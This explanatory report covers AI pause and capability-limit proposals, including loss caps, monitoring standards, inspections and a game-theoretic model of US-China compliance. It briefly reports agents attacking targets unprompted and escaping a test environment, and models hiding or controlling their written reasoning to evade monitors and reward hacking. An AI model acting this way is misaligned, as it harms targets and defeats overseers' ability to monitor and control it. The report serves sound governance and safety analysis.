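The ban would mean forgoing any benefits that more capable AI might bring, including new medicines and faster economic growth. Scher and colleagues accept this loss and point out that people could keep using existing models and developing specialised ones. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledges that much more is at stake than in earlier bans. The market for the ozone-depleting chemicals phased out under the Montreal Protocol was worth about $10 billion, which is tiny compared with the AI industry.

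A shorter pause would be less burdensome, and some people hope AI systems could solve the alignment problem during such a pause. Scher and colleagues reply that systems too weak to be dangerous may also be too weak to solve it, while stronger ones might be untrustworthy. That is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that the halt must last for decades.

The treaty would have governments track and question AI researchers and monitor large computers, and Scher warns that these powers could be used for political repression. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because superintelligence under human control might give one to ten people unrivalled power. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control as safeguards. These might work in a country with independent courts, but they would do little for a Chinese researcher whom the government already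 distrusts.

Under the treaty, the United States would give up its lead. Scher and colleagues admit this, but estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The lead in models may therefore be worth less than it seems. The lead in computing power is larger and may last longer, and an equal cap would make most of it useless for training. To sign the treaty, an American president would have to believe that superintelligence was dangerous even under American control.

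Countries outside the treaty could keep working towards superintelligence. MIRI replies that they would struggle to get chips if the United States, China and their allies controlled the supply. Members could also offer them computing time for joining, ban imports of their AI services and forbid researchers from helping them. MIRI concedes that better algorithms could eventually let a country with few chips catch up, but expects this to take many years. That may be optimistic if algorithmic progress is close to the upper estimate, though a poor and isolated country would probably advance more slowly than today's leading companies.

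The hardest objection to answer is that neither the United States nor China wants such a treaty. Scher and colleagues said so in 2025, and Trump has since rejected slowing down. Their paper therefore outlines a gradual route that begins with joint declarations and research on verification. The two countries would then tell each other about their main AI systems and data centres and give notice of large training runs. They would negotiate a cap only after these steps.

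## Capability limits proposed by AI companies

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks a halt like the one MIRI wants would be neither feasible nor desirable. But in 2026 Amodei and other AI leaders called for slower progress, and OpenAI proposed a common limit on how capable models may become. OpenAI's limit would be based on measurements of the model itself, whereas MIRI's would cap the compute used to train it.

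### From an open letter to a proposed limit

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested that leading developers might agree to limit how much AI capability grew each year, with an international authority to inspect them. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI and other AI companies signed an open letter. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) describes the letter as one of the forerunners of OpenAI's new proposal.

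Amodei's first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being told to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the internet. In 2023 he had seen little point in a slowdown, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about such dangers.

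The essay asked companies to admit outside evaluators, companies in democracies to coordinate their safety standards and pace, and governments to seek an agreement with China. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a possible system of checkpoints, in which a developer whose model reached a set capability level would need evidence of specific safety properties before going further. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump disagreed with it.

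Three further proposals followed in November:

| Proposal | What it would measure | What a developer would have to do to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, 22 November | Pretraining loss and other measurements | Wait until monitoring of AI reaches an agreed milestone |
| Amodei, 30 November | Capability thresholds that a qualified agency would set | Improve safety to match |
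| Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, 30 November | Perplexity and other evaluations | Show adequate safeguards, above all that people can still monitor the model |

Amodei also wants to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarises Altman and Brockman's argument that humans could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding.

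### Measuring how well a model predicts text

A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next in a text. To measure its pretraining loss, developers take text the model has not seen and look up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next:

loss = average of −ln(probability)

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose the test contains only two tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 80 and 20 percent. Its loss is (0.22 + 1.61) ÷ 2, or about 0.92, and its perplexity is 2.5. On average, it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave them 90 and 25 percent would have a loss of 0.75 and a perplexity of 2.1.

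These invented models are close to two real ones, GPT-4 and OpenAI's current flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the OpenAI essay in which Pachocki made the proposal, puts GPT-4 at about 0.91, and Astra scores 0.761. OpenAI measures the logarithm of perplexity, which is the same quantity as loss, on code from its internal software. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99. According to Pachocki, OpenAI's models started producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76.

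Developers measure this loss after the initial training on text and before most of the reinforcement learning that teaches the model to act on its abilities, so it gives an early warning. Loss can also keep falling for years, whereas ordinary benchmarks become useless once models answer nearly every question correctly.

### How a staged limit would work

Pachocki did not name a value. If the leading developers agreed on 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, each would test its model at intervals during pretraining, as the loss fell, and stop pretraining at 0.70. It could keep selling the model and improving it through reinforcement learning, but could not train a better predictor until monitoring had reached the agreed standard.

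The standard might be that monitors catch 99 of every 100 planted attempts at sabotage. Developers now rely heavily on tools that read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. These tools may fail as models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning, so Pachocki suggests that developing a successor could be the first milestone. After meeting it, developers would move to a lower limit, such as 0.66, with a harder standard.

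There may be little time to agree on the first limit. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. OpenAI already has an unreleased model at 0.732. At the recent rate, it would reach 0.70 in

(0.732 − 0.70) ÷ 0.156 ≈ 0.2 years

or about two and a half months. Pachocki expects new and possibly transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be.

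It would also be difficult to decide how far apart to set later limits. Part of any text is unpredictable, so loss cannot fall to zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. As models approach that minimum, smaller reductions in loss may bring larger gains in ability.

Research would continue during each wait. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that companies would accumulate better training methods they were not yet allowed to use. If someone leaked or stole the methods, or one company broke the agreement, progress could suddenly catch up to where it would have been without the limits. They would therefore limit pretraining research as well, as MIRI's treaty would. However, they argue that the extra time could be worthwhile even if faster progress followed.

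### Equal loss and unequal ability

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and argued against basing a limit on loss alone. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but gives three drawbacks to using it this way, including that it does not capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the reply, gives these figures for OpenAI's models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks.

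| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. Epoch AI's *frontier ai capabilities accelerated* puts recent progress at about 15 points a year on its own version of the index. If the two scales are similar, a limit based on loss would have missed almost a year and a half of progress. A loss limit of 0.89 would also have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model.

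Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's scale, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 respectively. Caputo (2025) had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that rules built around pretraining would weaken as companies found other ways to improve their models.

Loss is still informative because, in Kaplan's view, it tends to give a lower bound on capability, though not an upper one (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). A developer with a very good base model can probably make something powerful from it. Between June and November 2026, the loss of Anthropic's best models fell from 0.250 to 0.225 while their scores rose from 169.9 to 186.3. A limit on loss might therefore have slowed that year's progress, though nobody can say by how much.

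Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that reinforcement learning alone could turn one of today's base models into an AI researcher better than any human. If so, the limit would be less effective, because that system might then help build more capable AI without anyone crossing the limit.

### Making a model look worse than it is

Companies normally want their models' loss to be as low as possible, but a limit on how low it can go would give them a reason to make it look higher. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model gives Z a probability of zero, and since −ln(0) is infinite, a single Z in the test would make its loss infinite.

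An inspector would notice that trick, but others are harder to catch. According to 凤凰网's account, Kaplan mentions changing how training winds down, adding other training goals, and using formats that differ from those in the test. A company might have sound technical reasons for any of these, and the model could still be as good as ever after reinforcement learning.

Customers do not pay for low loss, so a company gives up almost nothing by raising it. Lowering a broad capability score is harder, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, then train the model a little further to check for hidden abilities. The auditors might still have to decide whether an unfamiliar training method was an attempt to cheat or a real improvement.

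### Why companies' figures are not comparable

Kaplan puts Anthropic's best internal model at 0.225 and OpenAI's best at 0.732. The companies use different test material and units, so the lower figure does not mean that Anthropic's model predicts text better.

AI companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two equally good models read the same passage, and each has a total loss of 80. The first company's software divides the passage into 100 tokens, so its average loss per token is 0.80. The second company's software divides it into 80, so its average is 1.00. A limit that bars average losses below 0.90 would stop the first company and let the second continue.

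Microsoft suggests dividing by the number of bytes instead, since that is the same for everyone. In the example, both models would score about 0.29 bits per byte. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Microsoft has tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's private code and got 0.819. The two companies split text the same way, so their scores can be compared directly, but Microsoft needed OpenAI to share its test.

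A company that trains on a lot of code like the code in OpenAI's test will also do better on it than one that trains mainly on novels. Larsen and colleagues think a neutral body could fairly easily assemble a shared test. The body would have to keep the text secret, because a company that knew the text could train a model to do badly on it.

### Kaplan's alternative

Kaplan also worries that a cap on pretraining would lead companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach a model bad habits if the rewards are badly designed. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments, and a fault in any one of them may teach a model to chase a high score instead of doing what people want.

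As evidence, Kaplan compares four Claude models that went through the same later training. From the weakest base model to the strongest, their misalignment scores in automated audits were 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, where lower is better. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because the best-scoring model, Fable 5.2, was also the most aware that it might be in a test.

OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 can control what it writes in its reasoning better than earlier models could. But he expects monitoring to improve along with the models and thinks unrestricted reinforcement learning is the greater risk. The published evidence does not show whether he is right, so limiting only one stage of training is risky.

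Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with three other measures:

- a capability score for the finished model
- direct tests of whether the model can evade monitoring
- a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research, and how far humans remain involved

Independent evaluators inside each company would check the results, including those for unreleased models. Companies would also wait a set number of days before using a new model to develop the next one.

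This combination would have distinguished o3 from GPT-4o, but it has weaknesses. A company can measure a model only after building it, and the score depends on how the company runs the tests. Kaplan's figures, for example, use the best internal settings for Claude and public settings for OpenAI's models. A low score also hurts a company commercially only if it sells the model, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest models are currently unreleased.

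### What the companies have done voluntarily

OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its test environment. Altman and Brockman say the pause came at a "real competitive cost". Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Brockman also said OpenAI stopped a quarter of its production engineering projects during a drive to improve security.

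Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that it would give the company time to improve its security and alignment work. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of technical staff had moved to safety work, that more than 100 others would follow, and that the company had fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Smaller research projects continued during the delay and will make up for some of the lost time.

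Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes the wait as experimental. The company's three unreleased models date from August, September and November, or about one every six weeks. At that pace, the rule would keep the newest model out of such research about a third of the time. Under the 60-day minimum Amodei wants in law, the next model would usually be finished before the wait ended, so the newest model would rarely be available for this research.

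Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the original date, the delay or the 14-day wait. Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in its stock market filing of 26 October, before Amodei's announcement on 30 November, eleven days after the company's shares began trading. A false statement to investors would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real. But the company decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the wait. According to Mowshowitz, the filing states that the call to slow down "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

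The White House Accords are broader but vaguer. Altman says the companies agreed under them to establish standards and best practices for safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to Anthropic's use of outside evaluators, but neither these steps nor the safety standards and practices are capability limits.

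### What METR could see at Anthropic

Independent evaluators are central to both Amodei's and Kaplan's plans. The best evidence on what such evaluators could achieve comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic invited METR to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's evaluators saw data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed staff.

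METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's index gave an estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI but considered that number very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

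Outsiders could not have learned much of this from released models. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that a public risk report Anthropic issued in August understated the acceleration. An evaluator with good access can therefore correct what a company reports about itself.

Readers cannot check METR's conclusions in the same way, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR could publish its overall conclusions on risk and disclose that there were redactions, but it acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret even the full evidence. For example, staff who used the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, which METR regarded as very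 weak evidence.

In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that publishing the causes of the acceleration would have given other developers a guide to going faster. States face the same trade-off with weapons inspections, because showing inspectors that they comply can also reveal information that helps rivals.

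Checking a limit might require less disclosure than METR's study did. An evaluator who had to report only whether a model had passed 0.70 could publish that result without explaining how the company trained it. But publishing a result does not enforce the limit. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Neither she nor METR can make the company act on that view.

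### From a company standard to an agreement between states

Even an agreement among American companies would need government help. Antitrust law may prevent competitors from jointly limiting their products, so Amodei has asked for narrow exemptions for safety work. He also argues that only legislation can ensure that every company complies.

An agreement between the United States and China would need a test that both countries trusted, probably with text in English and Chinese and a common unit such as bits per byte. Officials could run it in a neutral data centre like the one Harack and colleagues propose. Loss suits this arrangement well because the sealed computer would have to release only one number, but checking for gaming would require auditors to read the training code and data that each country most wants to protect.

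Tests and evaluators cannot reveal a model that a government has hidden, so the two countries would still have to count chips and look for undeclared data centres. They might have to look for fairly small ones, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 chips could do that much computing in ten months. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier in future without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run.

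A limit close to the current American frontier would have little effect on Chinese developers for several months, because they are behind American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates the gap at six to seven months, and at 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not learn from American models and methods. Beijing might find the limit easier to accept than the inspections, while Washington would worry about its lead. ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow down and probably still stay ahead, because Chinese companies would have fewer new American advances to copy.

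Military projects would be harder to include. Pachocki, Altman and Brockman address AI developers, and Amodei's law would apply to frontier companies, so a government laboratory might fall outside all of their proposals. An army could also take a commercial model that complied with the limit and secretly train it further with reinforcement learning. This would not change the model's pretraining loss, even if its abilities improved as much as they did from GPT-4o to o3. Inspectors would have to test the army's finished model to detect this, and neither government is likely to allow that.

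The two governments would also have to agree on when monitoring was good enough to move to the next limit. If each had a veto, the one that was behind could use it to hold the other back. But methods for monitoring AI are less sensitive than methods for training it, and Bessent has already said he expects the two countries to exchange testing methods.

### No number and no enforcer

Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. In *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Stanciuc (2026) notes that Pachocki gave neither a first value nor a starting date. Amodei would leave the thresholds to an agency and proposes no values for it to consider. Because none of these proposals specifies a limit, a company can support all of them without changing its plans.

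Critics also point to the companies' conduct. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models after their leaders had called for a slowdown. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects to Amodei's argument that Anthropic can improve the industry by setting a good example from the front, because staying there requires the company to keep racing, which encourages its rivals to race too.

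The companies reply that caution puts a company at a disadvantage if its rivals do not share it. Altman calls the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes the OpenAI post as saying that standards must allow for different technical approaches and that interpreting them will require some judgment. Pachocki describes publishing OpenAI's figures as a first step, and Anthropic and Microsoft have since published theirs. On enforcement, Amodei says compliance should be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine.

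OpenAI could set a limit on loss for itself, even if it cannot choose one for companies whose loss it cannot yet compare with its own. It has the test, the data and a range in which its chief scientist expects unpredictable new abilities, so it could promise to stop at a loss of 0.70 until outside evaluators had approved its monitoring. If its rivals did not follow, the promise could expire after a few months. Larsen and colleagues would support even an incomplete limit on loss if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because companies could improve the standard once it existed.

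## A model of how long a verified US-China pause could last

In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a plan by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan detailed how the United States and China could slow AI development together and then pause it for five years. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, used a mathematical model in November to study how long such a pause could last. In the main example, the two governments could sustain it for about 19 months.

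### Plan A

AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, recommends the group's proposal, Plan A, but does not predict that it will happen. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent.

In the plan, the two governments reach a deal in 2029. Without it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. In the early 2030s companies train stronger models under a shared capability limit, which both countries raise at the same time. In 2035 development pauses at AI about as good as the best human experts. Researchers then use huge numbers of these AIs to work on alignment, and development restarts in 2040.

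Each country first declares its chips and data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the plan, explains how inspectors would trace existing chips through the makers' customer records and watch the factories that produce new ones. The chips would go to licensed data centres that the other country could audit. The project estimates that governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips and have the monitoring equipment ready in one to two years, whereas Harack and colleagues expected five years of serious effort.

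Data centres used for training would also publish activity logs, including model designs and training methods. Data centres that serve customers would stay private, and companies would keep their models' weights. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as basically an arms control deal, but no arms control treaty has required this much openness.

American companies would have to publish the methods that keep them ahead, and the United States would let China catch up. China would admit American auditors and give up the chance to overtake the United States in secret. In return, it would gain parity in a race it is losing, though Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders may still believe that their position will improve with time.

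Each country would also give the other a way to destroy any chips it built after the deal, in case the deal collapsed. The chips could be designed to stop working unless the rival kept sending them a code. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the rival could seize them with less risk of a world war.

Hiding 1.5 percent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips would mean hiding about 300,000 chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project estimates that a country hiding this share of its computing power would need more than a decade to reach runaway AI progress. Kokotajlo argues that if a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, the big declared data centres could do so in months, so having no deal would be even more dangerous. But he also worries about smuggling, because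 Beijing cannot prove that it is complying if it does not know where its smuggled chips are.

### Catching up with a paused leader

Gan models a leader and a follower, in effect the United States and China. Their computing power keeps growing during the pause:

K(t) = K₀ × e^(g × t)

Here K₀ is the computing power at the start, t is the number of months since then, and g is the monthly growth rate. Gan sets g at 0.116, so computing power doubles every six months. In the model, quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles once a year.

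Capability runs on a scale from 0, an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, an AI better than human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader would need 18 months to get from 0 to 1. The follower makes progress in two ways, through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods, which Gan calls diffusion:

follower's monthly progress = a × e^(γ × t) × φ(F_B) ÷ φ(0) + δ × (F − F_B)

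- F is the leader's capability and F_B is the follower's.
- a is the speed of the follower's own research at the start, for an AI at level 0 (0.0016 a month).
- γ is the growth rate of its research capacity (0.058 a month).
- φ is the productivity of research at a given capability, which rises tenfold between 0 and 1.
- δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month (10.6 percent). If the follower overtakes, diffusion stops.

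Suppose the leader pauses at 0 with the follower 0.058 behind. At first, diffusion adds about 0.0062 a month and the follower's own research adds 0.0014. Once the gap has halved, diffusion adds only 0.0031. The follower starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up, because there is less left to copy as the gap narrows. Gan chose a and δ to fit the lag and catch-up time, which come from the AI Futures Project, and did not measure these speeds.

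On these numbers, the United States could pause alone for up to a year without China overtaking it. This fits Kokotajlo's more recent view that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, since Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress.

In a joint pause, neither country's capability changes, so the gap between them stays the same, but both keep adding chips. After two years, research capacity is four times as large, and a follower that started cheating then would catch up in 5.74 months. Comparing only the two countries' models would show no change in the balance between them.

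### The temptation to cheat

Gan then asks whether two self-interested governments would keep to the pause. Each chooses to pause or to advance in secret, and the result has a value to each country on an invented scale:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Country advances** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

These values combine the chance of survival, a share of strategic control and the cost of development. Each country values survival at 1 and full control at another 4, and it expects half of that control, worth 2, unless one side breaks out. If both pause, the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent and development costs each country 0.2, so the value to each is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent and the cost is 0.8, so the value is 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.

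Both countries would therefore gain 1.5 from a joint pause. But without monitoring, each does better by advancing, whichever choice the other makes, so they race.

Monitoring can change this if it exposes a cheat in time for the other country to restart its own programme. The time available is the response window. For a cheating follower, Gan sets it equal to the catch-up time, minus any delay in restarting. For a cheating leader, Gan simply assumes 12 months. If monitoring would produce m findings a month on average, the chance of catching a cheat within a window of w months is

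1 − e^(−m × w)

Complying is worth 2.5 to a country. Cheating is worth 3.2 if it is not caught in time and 1.0, the value of a race, if it is. Cheating is therefore no better than complying when the chance of being caught in time is at least 32 percent, which requires m × w to be at least 0.383. With a 12-month window, m has to be at least about 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average.

Monitoring also has to be worth its price. In the main example, each country pays 27 × m. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the pause, so m can be at most 0.0556. The shortest window that satisfies both conditions, which Gan calls the critical window, is

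0.383 ÷ 0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the burden of monitoring would outweigh the benefit of the pause for each country. Even before then, cooperation in the model is possible but not guaranteed, because both governments will still race if each expects the other to cheat.

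### What would make the pause last longer

| Change to the main example | Critical window plus any delay (months) | Pause can hold until month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Cannot start |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| A country needs two months to restart | 8.89 | 10.9 |

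In Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring makes the agreement last almost to the end of the 36-month pause. A country that started cheating after month 31.8 could not catch up before the planned restart. This is a good argument for work on cheaper sensors and meters, even when existing ones can already detect cheating.

Under matched safety research, the follower would promise to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors would check that it did. In Gan's illustration, this lowers the chance of catastrophe during cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent. That makes the pause more valuable, so cheating is less tempting and both countries are willing to pay more for monitoring.

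The pause is harder to maintain if the follower has as much computing power as the leader. Gan considers a follower that is still six months behind but relies entirely on its own research. It would catch up in 4.4 months, because its research does not slow down as the gap closes. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Neither country would pay for that at the original price, but at half the price an agreement could at least begin.

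The main example may underestimate how fast the follower can do its own research. It assumes the follower's research is only as fast as the leader's would be with 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power. In Epoch AI's incomplete 2025 count of large clusters, China had about a fifth as much computing power as the United States. In one of Gan's variations, the 1.7 percent rises to about 18 percent and the follower copies correspondingly less. The pause then holds only until month 2.5.

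If the two countries are also equal in capability, a country that cheats takes the lead immediately, and the outcome depends on how large a lead it needs to dominate. If it needs a lead equal to 12 months of progress at full speed, the pause can hold until month 12.4. If six months is enough, the pause can't start. Plan A would bring the countries close to this position before its pause began, because it makes research public and raises a single limit for both.

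### How much the dates depend on the assumptions

Gan points out that there is no evidence for how much value countries place on survival and control. Small changes to these values greatly affect how long the pause would hold. If the leader expected to win 55 percent of strategic control in a race instead of half, the pause would hold only until month 10.8, because the follower would gain less from cooperating. At 60 percent, it would hold until month 2.9.

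A greater fear of catastrophe can weaken the agreement. Elsewhere in the paper, a full-speed race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. A leader that believed this figure would rather keep waiting than restart after catching a cheat, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. After about six months of safety research, the risk from a race would fall enough to make the threat credible. The pause could therefore hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

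The benefits of a pause also depend on whether the first country to reach the top of the scale afterwards can end the danger from the other's AI. In Gan's simulations, a two-year joint pause lowers the chance of catastrophe to 7 percent if that country can, but the chance is 79 percent if it can't.

A 32 percent chance of detection would probably not reassure a defence ministry. It makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a government that cheated anyway would go undetected 68 percent of the time. To catch 90 percent of cheats within the first 12-month window, the countries would need about six times as much monitoring, which would cost each of them 5.2, more than three times what the pause is worth. Gan also assumes that every finding is true. The sensors tested in 2026 produced regular false alarms, and in this model a single false finding could restart the race.

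Overtaking a paused leader may not be decisive either. If the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited until the planned restart at month 36, the follower would pass the leader's frozen level. But the leader would still reach the top of the scale first, at month 39.6. The model therefore applies only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example for carrying out a cyberattack.

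Gan's follower can put its whole research programme into cheating, whereas a country cheating under Plan A would have only its hidden chips. By Gan's rule, 1.5 percent of a country's chips could do about 12 percent of its research. Capacity doubles every year, so the cheating country would need about three years of growth to make up the difference. This would move the main example's limit to about month 55, close to the end of Plan A's five years. The change favours the plan, but hidden sites are harder to detect than cheating at declared sites, so each detection would take more resources.

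Gan also leaves out the military secrets that monitoring may reveal, counting only the resources it takes. If that exposure raised the cost of monitoring by 75 percent in the main example, the agreement could not start.

### Earlier models of races and inspections

In Coe and Vaynman's model, deals fail because inspections endanger the inspected state. Gan's model treats inspections as safe but expensive, and a deal can fail because the countries will not pay for enough of them. A real agreement would face both problems. A shrinking response window would also make inspections more dangerous to the inspected state, since inspectors would need more access to detect cheating sooner.

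Gan cites a 2024 model of international technology races by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, which studies how uncertainty about a rival's abilities and the decisiveness of winning affect countries' safety precautions. In the 1990s, Avenhaus and Canty analysed how quickly inspectors must detect a violation to deter it. Gan adds a link between what deterrence requires and the growth of computing power. Others had already noted that new technology could make deterrence temporary. Gan's model calculates a date when deterrence would end, but it uses invented values.

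### Freezing chip stocks as well

The researcher Tom Davidson criticises Plan A for letting chips pile up during the pause. *Plan A*, the project's list of suggestions for further work, repeats his term for these chips, "dry tinder". If the deal collapsed, companies could quickly use them all to build stronger AI. In Gan's example, progress that would take 18 months at the start of a three-year pause takes the leader only 3.6 months after it.

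If the two countries also stopped adding chips and Gan's other numbers stayed the same, a follower would need about 15 months to catch up, whether it started cheating in the first month or the thirtieth. That is more than twice the critical window, so the growth of computing power would no longer limit how long the pause could last. A freeze might also be simpler to check, because any growth in a country's chip stock would break the rules.

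But better algorithms have much the same effect as more chips, and Epoch AI's researchers estimated that algorithms improve at a rate not much slower than the growth Gan assumes for chips. A freeze on chips would therefore prolong the pause only if research on algorithms also slowed. Scher and colleagues propose limits on both chips and algorithm research.

Davidson's version would allow progress in algorithms and restrict chips. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative but prefers to let chips accumulate, because governments can't undo an algorithmic discovery the way they can destroy chips. Safer methods might also need ten times as much computing power, which the extra chips would supply. China might object to a chip freeze because it would preserve the American lead in chips.

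Plan A relies instead on the threat to destroy new chips. Davidson doubts that a government would carry out this threat if its rival could retaliate in kind and wreck an economy that had come to depend on AI. Kokotajlo replies that carrying out the threat should be very damaging, so that countries do it only against something worse. But a government unsure how dangerous its rival's project was might hesitate, and the rival would then have years of extra chips.

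Governments that did not want to freeze or destroy chips could sign a treaty that shortens the deadline for detecting cheating each year and ends the pause early if inspectors can no longer meet it. In Gan's example, catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause, so detecting cheating after ten months is soon enough. A year later, catching up takes only 8.61 months, and the same inspection system would detect the cheating too late.
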